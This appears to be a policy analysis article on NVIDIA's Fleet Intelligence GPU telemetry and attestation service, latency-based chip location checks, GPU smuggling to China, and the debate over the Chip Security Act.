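A customer first installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each GPU server. The agent collects data on the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and on the server and its network connections. It streams this data, called telemetry, to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

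The agent also requests a signed attestation report from each GPU, covering its configuration and firmware. It sends the report to a separate NVIDIA attestation service, which compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the card's start-up firmware. The service then returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. These checks run daily, or when the customer requests one.

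The agent runs on the owner's server, but an owner who altered the attestation evidence on its way to NVIDIA would invalidate its signature. NVIDIA describes no signature for the telemetry, so an owner could probably edit the published agent to report that a busy GPU is idle.

It is less clear how the dashboard determines a server's location. It groups servers into "compute zones", which NVIDIA describes as machines that the customer enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. This suggests that the customer supplies the location. If so, an owner could enrol a server in Kuala Lumpur and then send it to Shenzhen without changing the entry.

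Attestation identifies the GPU by its signature but would not reveal the move, because the GPU cannot detect its own location. The GPU in Shenzhen could still sign its evidence, and the owner could route it through a computer in Kuala Lumpur so that it arrived from a Malaysian internet address. NVIDIA's service would correctly report that the evidence came from a genuine GPU with approved firmware.

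Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only on the last two. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, NVIDIA relies on the agent's unverified report of which chips are present. A modified agent could keep reporting 1,000 H100s after the owner had sold them. NVIDIA has not explained why it doesn't offer attestation on Hopper. Those GPUs already produce signed reports for confidential computing, so they don't obviously lack the necessary hardware.

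| What NVIDIA wants to know | Basis on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Basis on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Which GPU is reporting | The GPU's signature | The agent's report |
| Whether its firmware is approved | The GPU's signature | The agent's report |
| How heavily the owner is using it | The agent's report | The agent's report |
| At which site the owner enrolled it | The owner's entry | The owner's entry |
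| Whether the owner has enrolled every GPU | The owner's choice, unless NVIDIA checks sales records | The same |

Customers can also download reports that list their GPUs and the result of each check. A customer could edit these reports, so BIS would be safer getting the results from NVIDIA's service.

### Location by signal delay

A better location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

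*d* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *v* is the signal's speed. The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, because light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space and the signal has to go there and back. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer if the owner might have a radio link, since radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

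A chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be in mainland China. Even Sanya, at the southern end of the Chinese island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 20 in fibre. Ruling out China is harder from countries that border it. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 2.2 milliseconds to be sure that a chip was not in Nanning.

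An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so interfering with the timing can only make the chip seem farther away. This suits a rule that requires chips to be near an approved site, because delay cannot help an owner pass the test. It would not suit a rule that only required chips to be far from a forbidden place, because an owner could pass by delaying the reply.

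Honest owners will sometimes fail the test too, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and busy networks add delays. If a chip in Singapore took 30 milliseconds to answer a server in the same city, the result would show only that the chip was within 4,500 km of the server, an area that includes most of China. The server can safely repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because a reply can't arrive sooner than the distance allows.

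Using several servers narrows the area further if the verifier treats each delay as a maximum distance. The chip must then be where all the circles overlap, and extra delay only enlarges the circles. A program that instead looked for the point that best fitted all the delays would be easier to fool, because an owner could shift the estimate by delaying replies to some servers more than others.

The method's precision depends on the servers and the chip. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, while the Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, gives about 50 miles (80 km). A signal travels 32 km through fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the best case requires a nearby server and a chip that answers almost immediately.

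Signing also takes time. A signing time of 10 milliseconds would add 1,500 km to the maximum distance. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who made the chip sign faster could then keep it farther away than the calculated maximum, as with the GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested. A chip could avoid most of the delay by sending a quick reply that only it could compute, then signing a record of the exchange afterwards.

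### Why the chip has to answer for itself

If the agent instead answered without involving the GPU, an owner could run it on a cheap computer at the approved site while the GPU worked in another country. The computer would answer within a millisecond, and that delay would be genuine, but it would indicate the computer's location rather than the GPU's.

If only the GPU can sign, the computer at the approved site has to forward the random number to the GPU and wait for the signature. The total delay then includes the trip to the GPU and back. An owner who extracted the GPU's key could still put it in a decoy, but that is much harder than editing a program.

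The trusted server also has to measure the delay. If the agent on the host measured it and sent NVIDIA the result, an owner could edit the agent's published code to report 4 milliseconds instead of 40.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence infers location from telemetry and communication delays. NVIDIA's own descriptions of the service explain how it checks a GPU's identity and firmware but not how it establishes location. The location check would be fairly hard to fake if NVIDIA's servers time a reply signed by the GPU. If they instead time a reply from the agent, which runs on the host, an owner could fake the location with one spare computer. The servers seem more likely to time the agent on Hopper GPUs, for which the service offers no attestation.

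### Detecting diversion without preventing it

A defender of Fleet Intelligence could argue that it is worthwhile despite these weaknesses, because its purpose is to detect missing chips. An owner can defeat a meter by making it stop counting, but hiding missing chips from a tracking system requires faking convincing reports from them for years. On Blackwell GPUs with a properly timed check, faking those reports would require extracting keys.

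Turning the agent off would attract attention. Suppose a neocloud has enrolled 10,000 GPUs and 1% of them are out of service on an average day. NVIDIA would then expect about 100 GPUs not to report. If the neocloud shipped 2,400 to China, that number would rise to nearly 2,500 overnight. A smuggler might instead remove five a day, which would hardly change the number from one day to the next. But most GPUs under repair start reporting again, and the ones in China would not. NVIDIA could list every GPU that had not reported for a month and ask the neocloud to show each one to an inspector.

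A neocloud that had smuggled GPUs might claim that it had scrapped them. GPUs do fail, so NVIDIA would need a rule for handling such claims, such as requiring customers to return dead GPUs.

NVIDIA can also withhold future chips, which gives it leverage over the owner that no program on the host could provide. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia. The executive said that if promising to use the tool would help the company's customers get approval for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

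The threat of losing future chip supply works best on companies that expect to stay in business. Suppose a buyer could sell 2,400 chips in China for $10,000 more than it paid for each, a gain of $24 million. An established neocloud that expected to earn more than $24 million from NVIDIA's next few generations of chips would lose money on the deal if NVIDIA found out and cut it off. The threat has little effect on a shell company set up to place a single order, because it has no future supply to lose.

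The tool may also make it harder for NVIDIA to say it did not know its chips were being diverted. The company would receive daily reports from its customers' GPUs, and would find it harder to explain why it had not noticed when thousands of them stopped reporting. According to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang planned to tell senators on 3 December that NVIDIA had not knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he conceded at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA's chips into China.

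### A smuggled chip without the agent

The hardest case for the tool is a chip in China whose holder never installs the agent. Without the agent, the GPU still starts with NVIDIA's signed firmware and an ordinary driver, and it trains models as fast as any other GPU of its type. Even if installed, the agent could not slow the GPU down, because NVIDIA designed it only to read data.

NVIDIA would receive no reports from this chip, but it also receives none from lawful GPUs outside the scheme. To recognize a missing report, NVIDIA would need a record of which chips should be reporting and who bought them.

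If the chip had gone to a neocloud that had to enrol it, NVIDIA would trace the missing reports to that company. If it had gone to an ordinary business through a server maker and a reseller, nobody would expect a report, because the requirement covers only neoclouds. A smuggler can exploit this by posing as another kind of customer. If a chip disappeared between the factory and the data centre, before anyone enrolled it, NVIDIA would notice only if it followed up on chips that had never reported.

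In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS describes, the shell company needed its 2,400 chips in place only while inspectors visited. If the requirement had applied and the company had counted as a neocloud, it would have had to keep the chips reporting after the visit. The tool might not have prevented the smuggling, but NVIDIA might have discovered it within weeks. The people behind the company would then have needed a new shell company for their next order, and investigators would have had more recent evidence.

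But the 2,400 chips would still be in China and working at full speed. Under Petrie's firmware licence, the same chips would stop working when their stored licences ran out, which would take at most 27 days in the earlier example. Tracking can make it harder to repeat a successful diversion, while a licence also removes most of the benefit of the first one. The first diversion may matter most to a government worried about a few large clusters.

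Some Chinese users can rent chips that stay in an approved data centre instead of smuggling them, and every location check would then pass. In November, BIS issued rules meant to stop companies from getting round the export controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to Martin, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. NVIDIA says it is applying them worldwide. Enforcing the rules requires finding out who is renting a GPU, which can't be determined from the agent's telemetry or the GPU's signature.

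### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the Senate has a matching bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to carry or come with a "chip security mechanism".

The definition of that phrase determines how much of this would depend on the owner's server. The Senate bill defines the phrase as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", so a program on the host could qualify. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, presents this openness as an advantage because chip makers could use any feasible method.

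A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in July 2025 went further and listed examples, including regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips, and location checks by signal delay. The first two need no technology in the chip. Huizenga's proposed version for the 2026 defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would first have the Commerce Secretary assess which mechanisms could provide "reliable verification".

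A lot depends on how Commerce would interpret "reliable". If it accepted reports from an agent on the host, NVIDIA could probably comply with something close to Fleet Intelligence, but a smuggler could edit those reports or stop sending them. If it required a reply signed by the GPU itself, the identity check would at least happen in the device. A chip that failed either kind of check would still work.

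The bill's text seems to rule out requiring anything stronger. According to the passage that the Center for AI Safety quotes, nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The quoted words only prevent the Act from requiring such mechanisms, although the Center describes them as an explicit ban. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, but Commerce could not use the Act to impose Petrie's licence, because a chip without a valid licence would halt.

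The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it together with other limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text, and the chip bill was not yet law.

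### Who supports tracking and who objects

The bill's sponsors see it as a way to keep exporting chips while keeping track of them. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House committee, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for location checks based on signal delay in 2024, a year before the bill. The Center for AI Safety says a software update could add such checks without changing the hardware. That is plausible for chips that can already sign a fresh number, but the owner would have to install the update.

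The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because in it the company publicly stated that Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify where their chips are.

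The association's use of "untested" is better supported. Nobody has published a trial of location checks on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to falsify the results. A tool that works for cooperative customers, as Fleet Intelligence apparently does, could fail badly against a smuggler.

NVIDIA publicly objects to controls that could disable a chip or give someone hidden access to it. The dispute intensified in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A few days later, NVIDIA stated publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit such features and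 that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

This argument is reasonable against a kill switch but much weaker against a location check. A GPU that signs a random number from a server reveals its identity and approximate distance but gives the server no control over it. The Center for AI Safety also points out that a legally required location check would be public, unlike a backdoor, which is hidden and undocumented.

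When NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it maintained that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, and stressed that customers would install the software themselves. The claim about hardware tracking is accurate in the sense that a GPU does not report its location on its own. But the key inside a Blackwell GPU would make a location check hard to fake, and the service is now mandatory for some customers.

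Buyers also have reason to be wary because the telemetry shows NVIDIA how heavily they use their GPUs, which competitors would like to know. The audits also give an American agency a view of data centres in other countries. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add three chip measures, including this one, to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

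An agent on the host is easier for a suspicious buyer to accept than new firmware, because the buyer can read its code, watch what it sends and remove it. This also means the agent gives a government little control over a buyer who does not intend to cooperate. Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If such a law required the chip itself to check for the licence, the chip would need the kind of mechanism NVIDIA has said its chips should not have.
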